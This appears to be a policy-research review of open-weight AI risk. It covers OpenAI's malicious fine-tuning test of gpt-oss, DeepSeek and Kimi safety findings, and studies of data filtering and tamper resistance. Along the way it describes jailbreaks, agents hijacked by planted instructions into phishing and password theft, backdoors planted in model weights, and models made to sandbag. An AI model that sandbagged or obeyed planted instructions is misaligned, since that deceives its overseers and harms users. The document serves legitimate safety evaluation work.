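To see whether cutting the biology data had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model for which the company had not made this cut. They gave both models the same anti-refusal training. The two then scored about the same on general tests and on biology, so the cut had made no substantial difference.

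The researchers suggested that attackers might therefore gain little by adding biology text back. That may be right, but the result is also what one would expect if the filter had removed too little to matter. A model that reads half as many biology papers still reads a lot of biology. The two models may differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the filter's effect. Wallace and colleagues themselves listed restoring the filtered documents as something that might have produced a more dangerous model than theirs. (Other researchers have tested much stricter filtering.)

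### Results in cybersecurity

The cyber training achieved little. On the professional challenges, the fine-tuned model's gain over the original was within the margin of error, and OpenAI put the fine-tuned model's score 3 points below o3's. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded.

The team also used five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker has to carry out a whole operation. Every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues implied that models had some success with hints, but OpenAI wrote in the model card that no model solved any scenario even then. The paper's results are for a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card's are for the released one, which may explain the difference. It is also hard to tell from a zero how far a model is from succeeding, so a developer tracking progress would learn more from partial scores.

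gpt-oss never refused on these tests, so removing refusals couldn't help. Browsing rarely helped either, as the fine-tuned model didn't try it in 74% of attempts and found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from misjudging time limits, making mistakes with tools and abandoning promising approaches too early, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge.

An attacker can also just keep trying. To estimate how much this helps, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results, where pass@k is the percentage of challenges solved at least once in k attempts:

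pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and α reflects how much the attempts resemble each other. With α = 1 they are independent, while with α = 0.5 a hundred attempts are equivalent to only ten independent ones, because the model keeps making the same mistakes. On this curve, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That is a long extrapolation, since OpenAI ran only 16 attempts per challenge, according to the model card.

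Whether 367 attempts is a lot depends on the target. Someone attacking a live bank would probably set off alarms long before the last attempt, but someone searching a downloaded copy of open-source software for flaws can fail in private as often as they like, and gpt-oss-120b runs on a single graphics card. Wallace and colleagues drew the same distinction. This part of the evidence is not very reassuring about the second kind of attacker.

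### Why the unequal comparison helps OpenAI's case

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but not the three open models it was compared with. On some tests, gpt-oss could also browse the web and the other models could not. The team used jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into answering, to get past the other models' refusals. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they were underestimating the other models' worst-case capabilities.

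Comparing a fine-tuned gpt-oss with an untouched rival makes the conclusion about marginal risk safer, even though it looks unfair. The measured gap overstates the added risk whenever the same training would improve the rival. Suppose the fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 60 on some test and the untouched rival scores 56, a gap of 4 points. If the same training would lift the rival to 59, an attacker who could have used the rival gains only 1 point from the release of gpt-oss. OpenAI found a small gap even though this comparison should have inflated it.

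The comparison leaves out the cost to an attacker of running and altering each model. That cost can differ greatly between two models with the same score. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to fit on one graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory, while Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights and needs a server with many such cards. Wallace and colleagues listed ease of fine-tuning among the factors their scores didn't capture.

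A biology score also wouldn't show whether attackers could use gpt-oss to find weaknesses in OpenAI's closed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that attackers may be able to use an open-weight model this way against similar closed ones. This is relevant to gpt-oss because OpenAI trained it with techniques similar to those it used for o3.

The conclusion also depended on the release date. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking when they came out partway through the work. Releasing the same weights a few weeks earlier would have added more risk, because the best alternative was weaker. Each new release raises the baseline for the next, which is how the five developers in the earlier example reached the threshold.

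In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In their abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, they wrote instead that they believed the "net new harm" from the release was limited. This second claim, about marginal harm, is better supported.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to comment on the method before the release: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR (2025) made 17 of them. OpenAI counted nine of METR's as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to eight.

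In the review, OpenAI would consider only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, called for better elicitation or more tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days. METR saw an early draft of the paper and results from a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini, but it didn't assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. METR's nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over the published text. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, although it removed a reference to the early draft because OpenAI considered the contents confidential.

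Even so, the reviewers improved the evidence. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated the models, so OpenAI corrected it and reran them all. It also added training data on faulty procedures, reported how much of the model's failure came from refusals, and used a new test of the same skill with unpublished material. It declined to try the best-of-several-attempts method on every test because it expected little gain.

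METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for High. It described o3 as close to High because o3 had beaten the expert baselines on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so much seemed to depend on that one test. METR asked what a model would have to score to count as High. OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process", and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them.

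Outsiders therefore have to take it on trust that c(o3) < T. This matters more in biology than in cybersecurity. No model OpenAI tested, including o3, could complete a simulated cyberattack unaided, so there was probably room for a sizeable error. In biology, a fine-tuned gpt-oss that matched o3 was already near the threshold, and a better attacker might have needed only a modest improvement to cross it.

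### A firm that retrains the model and republishes it

In a footnote, METR identified a case that OpenAI's test didn't cover. OpenAI assumed an attacker with limited resources, but a legitimate company may have more. If a biology start-up did major retraining on gpt-oss and then published the new weights, the result would be outside OpenAI's threat model.

A start-up with $50 million and years of its own laboratory records could, without meaning any harm, retrain gpt-oss to help its scientists work out why experiments fail, then publish the model to attract customers. This would improve the model's ability to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, the skill in which gpt-oss fell furthest short of experts. Anyone who wanted a dangerous version could then start from the start-up's weights and spend a small sum removing any remaining refusals.

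OpenAI's bounding claim could be true of every attacker acting alone and still fail here, because the start-up and the attacker together spend more than the budget. OpenAI's experiment is also weak evidence about the outcome, because a company's private records could be much richer than the specialist data used in the experiment, which Wallace and colleagues called relatively small-scale and incomplete. They recognised that harmless training can produce dangerous ability as a by-product, but considered this only within the attacker's budget.

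It is normal for a company to republish a retrained model. OpenAI did so later in 2025 with gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that sort content according to a policy the user writes. They are fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss under the same licence, according to Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety*. This use is benign, but it shows how easily a well-funded organisation can retrain an open-weight model and release the result.

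Raising the budget to cover the start-up wouldn't solve the problem, because a company with $50 million can probably train a model of this quality from scratch, and the bounding claim would then no longer be about gpt-oss. The marginal claim is a better defence. In August 2025 the start-up could have used DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2 instead, and its published model might have been about as dangerous. But this defence works only while the alternatives are comparable, and gpt-oss was significantly better than them at this skill on TroubleshootingBench.

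### Cheaper computing and better tools

The price of computing tends to fall, so a fixed dollar budget buys more training each year. If the price halved every two years, a training run that cost $1 million in 2025 would cost $250,000 in 2029. OpenAI's results suggest that this alone wouldn't invalidate the claim, because most of the gain in biology came from cheap steps and the extra cyber training barely helped. Cheaper computing would mainly let more people do what OpenAI did. Because prices change, developers have a reason to state the budget in chip-hours as well as dollars.

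Better tools are a more serious problem. OpenAI tested the model with a fairly simple setup that had a browser or a terminal. Wallace and colleagues cited other researchers who had improved results with software that tracks progress and hands parts of a job to separate copies of a model. Such software could reduce many of gpt-oss's cyber failures, such as losing track of time or giving up early, and anyone can build it after the release without changing the weights. OpenAI acknowledged that, for this reason, its cybersecurity results were probably lower bounds. It described the biology tests as measuring "upper-bound capabilities", although the same limitation applies to them.

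Outsiders have kept working with the published weights. METR included gpt-oss-120b in its capability evaluations in 2025. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) is more relevant to modification. The researchers made several models, including gpt-oss-20b, sandbag (deliberately perform below their real ability), then tried to recover the hidden ability by adjusting selected parts of the network.

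On three tests, adding this technique to prefilling (writing the first words of the model's answer for it) raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b by about 17, 17 and 23 points. The gains were only 2 to 7 points when the researchers had first shown the model worked examples. A version of the technique that changed the weights beat ordinary fine-tuning across the models they tried, and its results varied less from run to run.

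This doesn't show that OpenAI missed anything dangerous. The experiment concerned hidden ability, and gpt-oss wasn't known to have any. But OpenAI couldn't have tested with the technique, which came out more than a year after the release, and an attacker who downloaded the weights in 2025 can use it now. Training material improves too. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) describes how open models gained hazardous ability when fine-tuned on a frontier model's harmless-looking answers.

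### How to describe the attacker

The meaning of a bounding claim depends on the budget assumed for the attacker, but developers rarely describe attackers in enough detail to check that assumption. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compared the safety policies of twelve AI developers as of April 2026. Some mentioned only "low skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and Cohere, Nvidia and Naver described no actors in either biology or cybersecurity. The start-up Magic had one of the most specific policies, which describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely published nothing on the subject, although they have the least control over their models after release.

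Zhang proposes that developers write down six attributes of each attacker before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial before seeing its results. Applying his list to OpenAI's 2025 scenario shows which assumptions are missing.

| Attribute | The attacker in OpenAI's test |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Strong machine-learning skills |
| Prior domain knowledge | Able to collect specialist data |
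| Organisational capacity | Not stated |
| Operational infrastructure | Strong infrastructure for training |
| Financial capacity | Computing worth millions of dollars |
| Time horizon | Not stated |

Time is the more important gap. OpenAI tested what an attacker could do in the summer of 2025, but what modifiers can do keeps growing after a release. A developer could state how long it expects the claim to hold, perhaps a year, and repeat the test when that period ends. If the new result was bad, it couldn't recall the weights, but it could warn hosts and governments, and it would know more before the next release.

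Organisation matters because a lone engineer and a team with three virologists would produce different training data on the same computing budget. Zhang also points out that the number of attempts in a test should reflect how many the attacker could make. By that standard, 12 attempts per challenge is suitable for an intruder who has to avoid detection but far too few for someone working offline.

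Researchers who test safeguards often define the attacker differently. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which borrows the term MFT, gives the attacker full control over the training data, the method and the number of training steps, with no financial limit. The attacker succeeds only if the altered model answers harmful requests and remains generally useful. This definition suits a test of whether refusals survive continued training, but not an inability claim, which means little unless it specifies the attacker's budget.

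### Repeating the test

OpenAI has since tested another modified model before launch, though this one was closed. In August 2026 it introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses security researchers' requests less often. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026), OpenAI said it had evaluated the model's cyber abilities beforehand and rated them High, one level below Critical. The modification was meant to help defenders, so this was a milder test than malicious fine-tuning, but OpenAI again tested the altered version separately.

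It is harder to tell how many other developers have adopted the method, since a company can run such a test without publishing it. Cost is unlikely to stop a large developer. One that has just trained a frontier model already has the staff, chips and software, and Wallace and colleagues published their outline partly so that others could follow it.

The 2025 argument worked because o3 was below High and gpt-oss was no better than o3, so it can't support the release of a much stronger model. By August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached High in cybersecurity, where every model that Wallace and colleagues evaluated had been well below it. A developer whose model surpasses o3 needs to either compare it with another model safely below the threshold or measure it directly against a published threshold. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High.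 They wrote that safe releases would then need new approaches, such as ways to prevent users from tuning a model for particular tasks, and more investment in society's defences.

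## DeepSeek and Moonshot: what was published about modified models

To argue that gpt-oss added little risk, OpenAI compared it with other models, including DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Both Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, but neither had made a similar safety argument.

### R1: a filter, and one sentence about fine-tuning

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025 under a licence that allowed free reproduction and broad reuse, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). This was the MIT licence, and the model card expressly permitted derivative works, including distillation to train other models. DeepSeek itself distilled R1 into six smaller models built on Qwen and Llama.

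The revised version of DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), includes a safety report. The report uses leaderboard scores that DeepSeek collected in April, so people who downloaded R1 in January didn't have it.

DeepSeek's own chat service has a filter that checks each question against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation and 11 safety standards to another model, DeepSeek-V3, and the service can then withdraw the answer. DeepSeek tested R1 with and without this filter. The score without it is useful to outsiders because it applies to a downloaded copy.

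The main in-house test had 1,120 questions in Chinese and English about discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics. GPT-4o graded the answers.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| R1 without the filter | 25.2% | 5.6% |
| R1 with the filter | 8.5% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 without the filter | 17.6% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion weights) | 13.8% | 5.4% |

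A downloaded copy of R1 gave unsafe answers three times as often as DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek described R1's built-in safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's, which is fair given these figures. It tested other companies' models with any filters those companies ran, so the comparison may understate R1's relative safety. But Qwen2.5, another open-weight model, gave unsafe answers about half as often as R1.

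On HarmBench, a public benchmark, R1's safety score was 89.3% with the filter and 35.0% without it. DeepSeek attributed R1's weak results there to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, so the low score doesn't mainly reflect dangerous help.

DeepSeek wrote that a public model is "vulnerable to further fine-tuning that could compromise inherent safety protections". It also warned that R1's reasoning could make dangerous plans, such as instructions for making explosives, more workable. The five parts of the safety report cover the filter, public benchmarks, the in-house test, other languages and jailbreaks. None is devoted to modified versions, the six smaller models, or how much R1 would help somebody build a weapon.

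DeepSeek recommended that companies offering R1 as a service add a similar filter. This is good advice for companies that choose to follow it, but it isn't a bounding claim.

### V4: no safety section

DeepSeek's V4 models were available by April 2026, and the larger one has 1.6 trillion weights. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has no safety section. DeepSeek doesn't discuss misuse or modified versions in the introduction, the conclusion, or the chapter on post-training and evaluation, although it had written about both for R1. The report includes results on maths, coding, search, office work and Chinese writing, and a survey of 85 DeepSeek staff about using the model for programming.

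DeepSeek may have done safety tests without publishing them. Either way, outsiders have no safety claim to check.

During post-training, DeepSeek adapted V4 to storing a large part of its weights at 4 bits, which probably makes the model's safety training less fragile when the weights are rounded. Rounding a model to 4 bits can undo safety changes that depend on small differences in the weights, as the unlearning experiments showed. A 4-bit copy of V4 should differ less from the model DeepSeek trained than it would have without this adaptation. DeepSeek did this to save memory and run the model faster, and published no measurement of its effect on safety.

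In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026), DeepSeek reported that a later model had set a new record among open models on cybersecurity tasks. It presented this as an achievement, but hacking ability is also one of the dangerous capabilities that a safety case would have to bound. DeepSeek can evidently measure this ability in the released model, and could run the same tests on a copy it had fine-tuned for hacking.

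### Kimi K2 and K3

Moonshot included safety tests in its technical report on Kimi K2, released in July 2025. It used Promptfoo, an automated testing tool, to generate hostile prompts, and compared K2's answers with those of DeepSeek and Qwen models. The tests included jailbreaks that adapt over several attempts. Because all of the attacks were prompts, the results are evidence of how K2 responds to hostile users, but not of how it behaves after someone retrains it.

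Moonshot's licence for K2 requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2", even if the product uses a modified version of the model. This requirement protects Moonshot's credit for the model and is unrelated to safety.

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as a hosted service in mid-July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. According to TechInformed, it has since published them with a technical report and a custom licence. The delay gave outsiders a short time to test the model while Moonshot could still decide not to publish the weights.

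### What outside testers found

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, the updated R1-0528 and V3.1. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

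CAISI's announcement was openly political, quoting the Commerce Secretary as saying that "American AI dominates", but the gap between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss for that reason. The evaluation also included gpt-oss, an American open model, so it didn't only compare Chinese open models with American closed ones.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study, reached similar conclusions about R1. It found that R1 gave harmful answers to a substantial share of unsafe prompts and seemed much less safe than DeepSeek-V3, which raised the question of whether reasoning training had weakened its safety. The researchers also used R1 to write jailbreaks, which worked on R1 itself and on safety-trained models from Google and Meta. A poorly protected open model can therefore help people attack better-protected ones.

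The British and American institutes published their joint assessment of K3 on 23 July 2026, before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They tested only the model's hacking ability. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking. K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

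The institutes also tested K3 on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so this shows that K3 can attack small, poorly defended systems once someone has given it initial access.

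K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had to switch off system-level safeguards on the American closed models to measure their full ability, and customers normally use those models with the safeguards on.

CAISI also evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and V4 Pro in April 2026, but the summaries cover general ability, cost or censorship and report no tests of safeguards against misuse.

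### Released models and altered ones

All of these results are for models as their developers released them. CAISI's published summaries don't describe any tests of fine-tuned copies. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI noted that it had measured resistance to prompts, and that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards no matter how well those safeguards resist prompts.

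Because the safeguards are weak, some of the results are more informative about modified versions. If K3 attempts hacking tasks when asked, removing its refusals would add little, so its 32% score on ExploitBench is a reasonable estimate of what a version without refusals could do. Training the model on hacking tasks or giving it better tools could still raise the score. Nobody has published a test of K3 with those changes, so its worst-case ability could be well above 32%.

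Researchers have also shown how altered copies could harm their users. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes an attack by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe on a kind of built-in memory found in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a recent Qwen model. In a controlled experiment, they planted a lasting backdoor (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Someone could upload such a copy under a familiar name. If the developer signs the original files, users can check whether a copy matches them.

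### What Chinese rules and commitments ask for

China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to both open and closed models. *Beyond the Binary* describes them as focusing more on content control, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing advanced models for unexpected abilities. DeepSeek's filter fits this pattern, since one of its 11 standards requires answers to comply with local policies and laws.

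In September 2024, a Chinese national standards committee warned in the first edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework that flaws in a foundation model can pass to models made by fine-tuning or rebuilding it. The warning covers defects that spread by accident, and the framework is not legally binding. In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed voluntary commitments that included safety testing. DeepSeek released R1 the following month.

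The framework that Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI is the most specific Chinese document on open weights, and it recommends simulating tampering before release. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 shows that a Chinese developer can delay publishing weights for safety reasons.

These documents don't set a common standard for when to publish weights. One company can do minimal evaluation and then openly release the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release that way. *Beyond the Binary* identifies the same problem in other countries.

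### The case for publishing, and the critics' reply

DeepSeek said it released the smaller R1 models to give more people access to powerful AI that uses less energy, and to help researchers understand how reasoning models work. Moonshot also had a practical reason to publish its weights, since other companies can then serve the customers it can't. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that three days after Moonshot unveiled K3, demand had exceeded its computing capacity and it stopped accepting new subscriptions.

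CAISI's work gives some support to the argument that openness allows more scrutiny. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented chips and controlled the settings itself. For K3, which Moonshot had not yet published, the hosting arrangement limited the two institutes to a small selection of tests, and they had to estimate overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone.

But developers could get much of the same benefit by giving the weights to testers first, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, argues that the gap between the frontier that companies can control and the one they can't is shrinking. He quotes the UK AI Security Institute's warning that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's best hacking abilities become available without the same safeguards. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with these companies, but he also wrote that open models can look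 stronger than they are because they sometimes generalise less well.

A writer in Just Security wants American testing standards for jailbreaks, agent hijacking and backdoors, and claims that no Chinese model would come close to passing. On jailbreaks and hijacking, the results for R1-0528 support that claim, although CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than the other Chinese models it had tested. Such standards would protect businesses that run a model unchanged, but they wouldn't show whether its weights are safe to publish. An American model could pass, and someone could then train away its refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

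### How an unexplained release becomes a baseline

Any downloadable model counts towards the baseline for marginal risk, whether or not its developer gave a reason to think it was safe. The CVE-Bench scores from CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking show how this worked in 2025. CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in web software. The last column compares each model with the best earlier open-weight model in the table.

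| Open-weight model | Released | Score | Gain over the best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 26.7 | n/a |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 36.0 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | 42.2 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 36.7 | none |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 50.5 | 8.3 |

The best score nearly doubled in ten months, in steps of less than 10 points. This is close to the earlier example of five developers, except that nobody had agreed on a rule about the size of a step. A developer with a model scoring 50 would have added almost 8 points in October but nothing in December. (The pattern depends on the test: on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Kimi K2 Thinking scored below gpt-oss.)

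Someone also needs to check how many people use the baseline model and how many can run it, which a developer defending its own release has little incentive to do. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth of the Hugging Face downloads that R1 had at the same stage. Few people can run K3 themselves, since its 2.8 trillion weights would take up about 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. A much smaller model with the same scores as K3 could therefore add considerable risk.

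The published scores may also overstate what the models can do. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, but CAISI (2026) found it closer to the older GPT-5 on tests CAISI had committed to in advance. On CAISI's hacking challenges, Opus 4.6 solved 46% and V4 Pro an estimated 32%. If another developer relied on DeepSeek's comparison and assumed that V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6, it would conclude that releasing a model that solves 44% adds nothing to what people can already download. By CAISI's measurements, the release would add about 12 percentage points.

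## Deep Ignorance and models built to resist modification

Tests such as malicious fine-tuning and CAISI's evaluations estimate how dangerous a model is, or could become, but they don't change it. A developer can also try to make the worst derivative less dangerous. It can keep hazardous material out of the training data, so that a modifier has to teach the model the subject from scratch, or it can train a finished model so that its safeguards survive further training. Both methods are meant to increase the work needed to turn the released weights into a dangerous derivative.

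### How the filter worked

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the largest-scale test of the filtering approach so far that outsiders can examine in detail. The team, from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights. Some were trained on ordinary text and others on text with dual-use biology removed, meaning biology that could help with both medicine and weapons.

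The filter in Deep Ignorance had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". A language model had picked these terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, more than 90% of the total, stayed in the training data. The rest went to a classifier, a small model that sorts text, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. It was used to distinguish documents about the hazardous subject from those that just shared some of its vocabulary, such as a news report on food poisoning.

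Word searches need little computing power, and the classifier used only 0.83% as much as training the language model did. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

For the two filtered models described in most detail, the team screened the main training text with only the blocklist and deleted every document it flagged, about 8% of the total. The team used the classifier only on a smaller batch of higher-quality text, which one of the models was trained on at the end. There, the classifier cut the share of deleted documents from about 9% to 5%. The team chose to remove too much rather than too little, so the filtering also removed a lot of harmless text.

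### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is close to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. They didn't test whether the models could help build a weapon. Always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scored 46%, where blind guessing would score 25%, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options together and is scored on the probability it assigns to each one separately.

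On this version, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on multiple choice, but showed no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the same 24,453 documents that had supplied the blocklist. Two passes through the documents took about 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models learned some of the material, but *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policy readers, notes that their scores stayed well below the unfiltered model's. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps, often far fewer.

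A model trained on filtered data has little hidden knowledge that a small modification could uncover. To restore the missing knowledge, someone has to find the right text and train the model on enough of it.

Filtering also held up under harmless fine-tuning. Training on Wikipedia articles didn't change the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model so that harmful material scrambles its internal processing. This may be the most useful result for the thousands of ordinary derivatives. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service can accidentally weaken its refusals but is very unlikely to teach it virology.

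The developers attacked their own models, and they acknowledge that such attacks give only a lower bound on the worst case. They tried harmful fine-tuning, harmless fine-tuning and direct interference with the models' internal activations, but not merging or quantization. Quantization should matter less for these models than for models that went through unlearning, because a model trained on filtered data has no suppressed knowledge that rounding the weights could restore.

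### Knowledge in the prompt

A modifier can also give the model the missing facts without changing its weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions from abstracts of scientific papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail even with the abstract, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

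Deep Ignorance points out that someone who can find the right document could read it without a model, so the model adds little. That argument is good when the person needs one fact from one paper. It is weaker for a model that could combine fifty papers and work out why an experiment failed. A 6.9-billion-parameter model can't do that, so the experiment can't show how much a filtered frontier model would help someone who already has the relevant papers. The filter deliberately leaves general reasoning intact, which is the ability that improves most from one generation of models to the next.

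### Where filtering works less well

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and weaker than other open models of their size. They had no chat training, and the team stopped training once the unfiltered version got half the WMDP-Bio questions right. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters. A large model might also work out some of the filtered material from related subjects left in the training data.

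Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works when a developer removes a whole scientific field, but not for simple tendencies such as toxic language or for very narrow topics. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it fails for toxic language because a model can produce it without the precise facts it would need to explain virology.

Filtering is harder still for cybersecurity, because the same knowledge helps both attackers and defenders. A developer that removed everything about software flaws would have a worse programming assistant, which few would accept. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open question. Even a very good filter would therefore address only part of a developer's policy, and the cyber part of the safety case would need other evidence.

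### Training a finished model to resist

Most developers already have a trained model and would rather not start again, which makes tamper-resistant training attractive. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, one of the best-known methods. It begins with ordinary unlearning, which scrambles how the model represents hazardous text. The developer then simulates attacks by fine-tuning the model on hazardous material, measures how much of the hazardous ability returns, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. Repeating this should make the model slow to relearn the subject. The researchers tested the method against up to 26 attacks, many of which they hadn't used in training.

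A related method, RepNoise, trains the model to turn its internal representations of harmful questions into near-random noise. In reported tests, the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after being fine-tuned on 10,000 harmful examples.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2024) checked both claims on the models the developers had released. They first repeated RepNoise's own test with the same code, data and settings. The original test had fed the attacker's examples to the model in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times, and that alone made the defence fail.

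TAR's developers claimed that it withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but it also proved fragile. For one or both methods, the result could change if testers ran the same attack with different software, slightly adjusted the training settings or changed the format of the test questions. All of these changes fell within the threat model the developers had stated.

A claim about a safeguard's worst case needs the worst result from many varied attempts, preferably ones the developer didn't choose. A single run, or an average of several, can make a weak defence look strong. Qi and colleagues also found that WMDP scores sometimes had little to do with whether a model had really lost a category of knowledge, so a low score on one test isn't enough to show that the knowledge is gone.

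They recommend narrower claims, and use safes as an example. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts, and a buyer can use it to judge whether the safe suits a jewellery shop or a bank.

### A common test in 2026

By 2026 researchers had proposed dozens of defences but had tested them on different data and against different attacks. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a shared test to make the results comparable.

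*TamperBench* puts each model through nine kinds of tampering and tries 40 settings for each kind. It then keeps the most harmful altered model among those that lost no more than 10% of their score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This limit excludes models that the attack has broken, which may agree to every request but give useless answers, making the attack look more dangerous than it was.

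Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama 3 with published defences, one of which used TAR. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or a useless reply) to 1 (a specific, convincing answer). Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it. The researchers concluded that none of the defences kept the model safe once someone could alter it.

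These tests measured refusals, so they don't contradict the results for filtering. Hossain and colleagues note that their software could also evaluate filtered models, though they didn't focus on them. There are also threats besides fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that people who run a model themselves can often manipulate its prompts or internal signals with far fewer resources than fine-tuning takes.

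### Does filtering work better in larger models?

A developer deciding whether to filter the training data of a model with hundreds of billions of weights would want to know how the protection changes with model size. Nobody has published a filtering experiment at that scale. The two main 2026 studies used smaller models than *Deep Ignorance* did, but each trained models of several sizes to look for a trend. Both used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of general biology.

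Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. An article on growing crops without soil might mention salmonella once, and the model loses less if only that passage is deleted. They estimated what share of the computing used to train an unfiltered model would be enough to match each filtered model's medical knowledge. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, that share was about one thirtieth with document filtering and less than one seven-thousandth with token filtering. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

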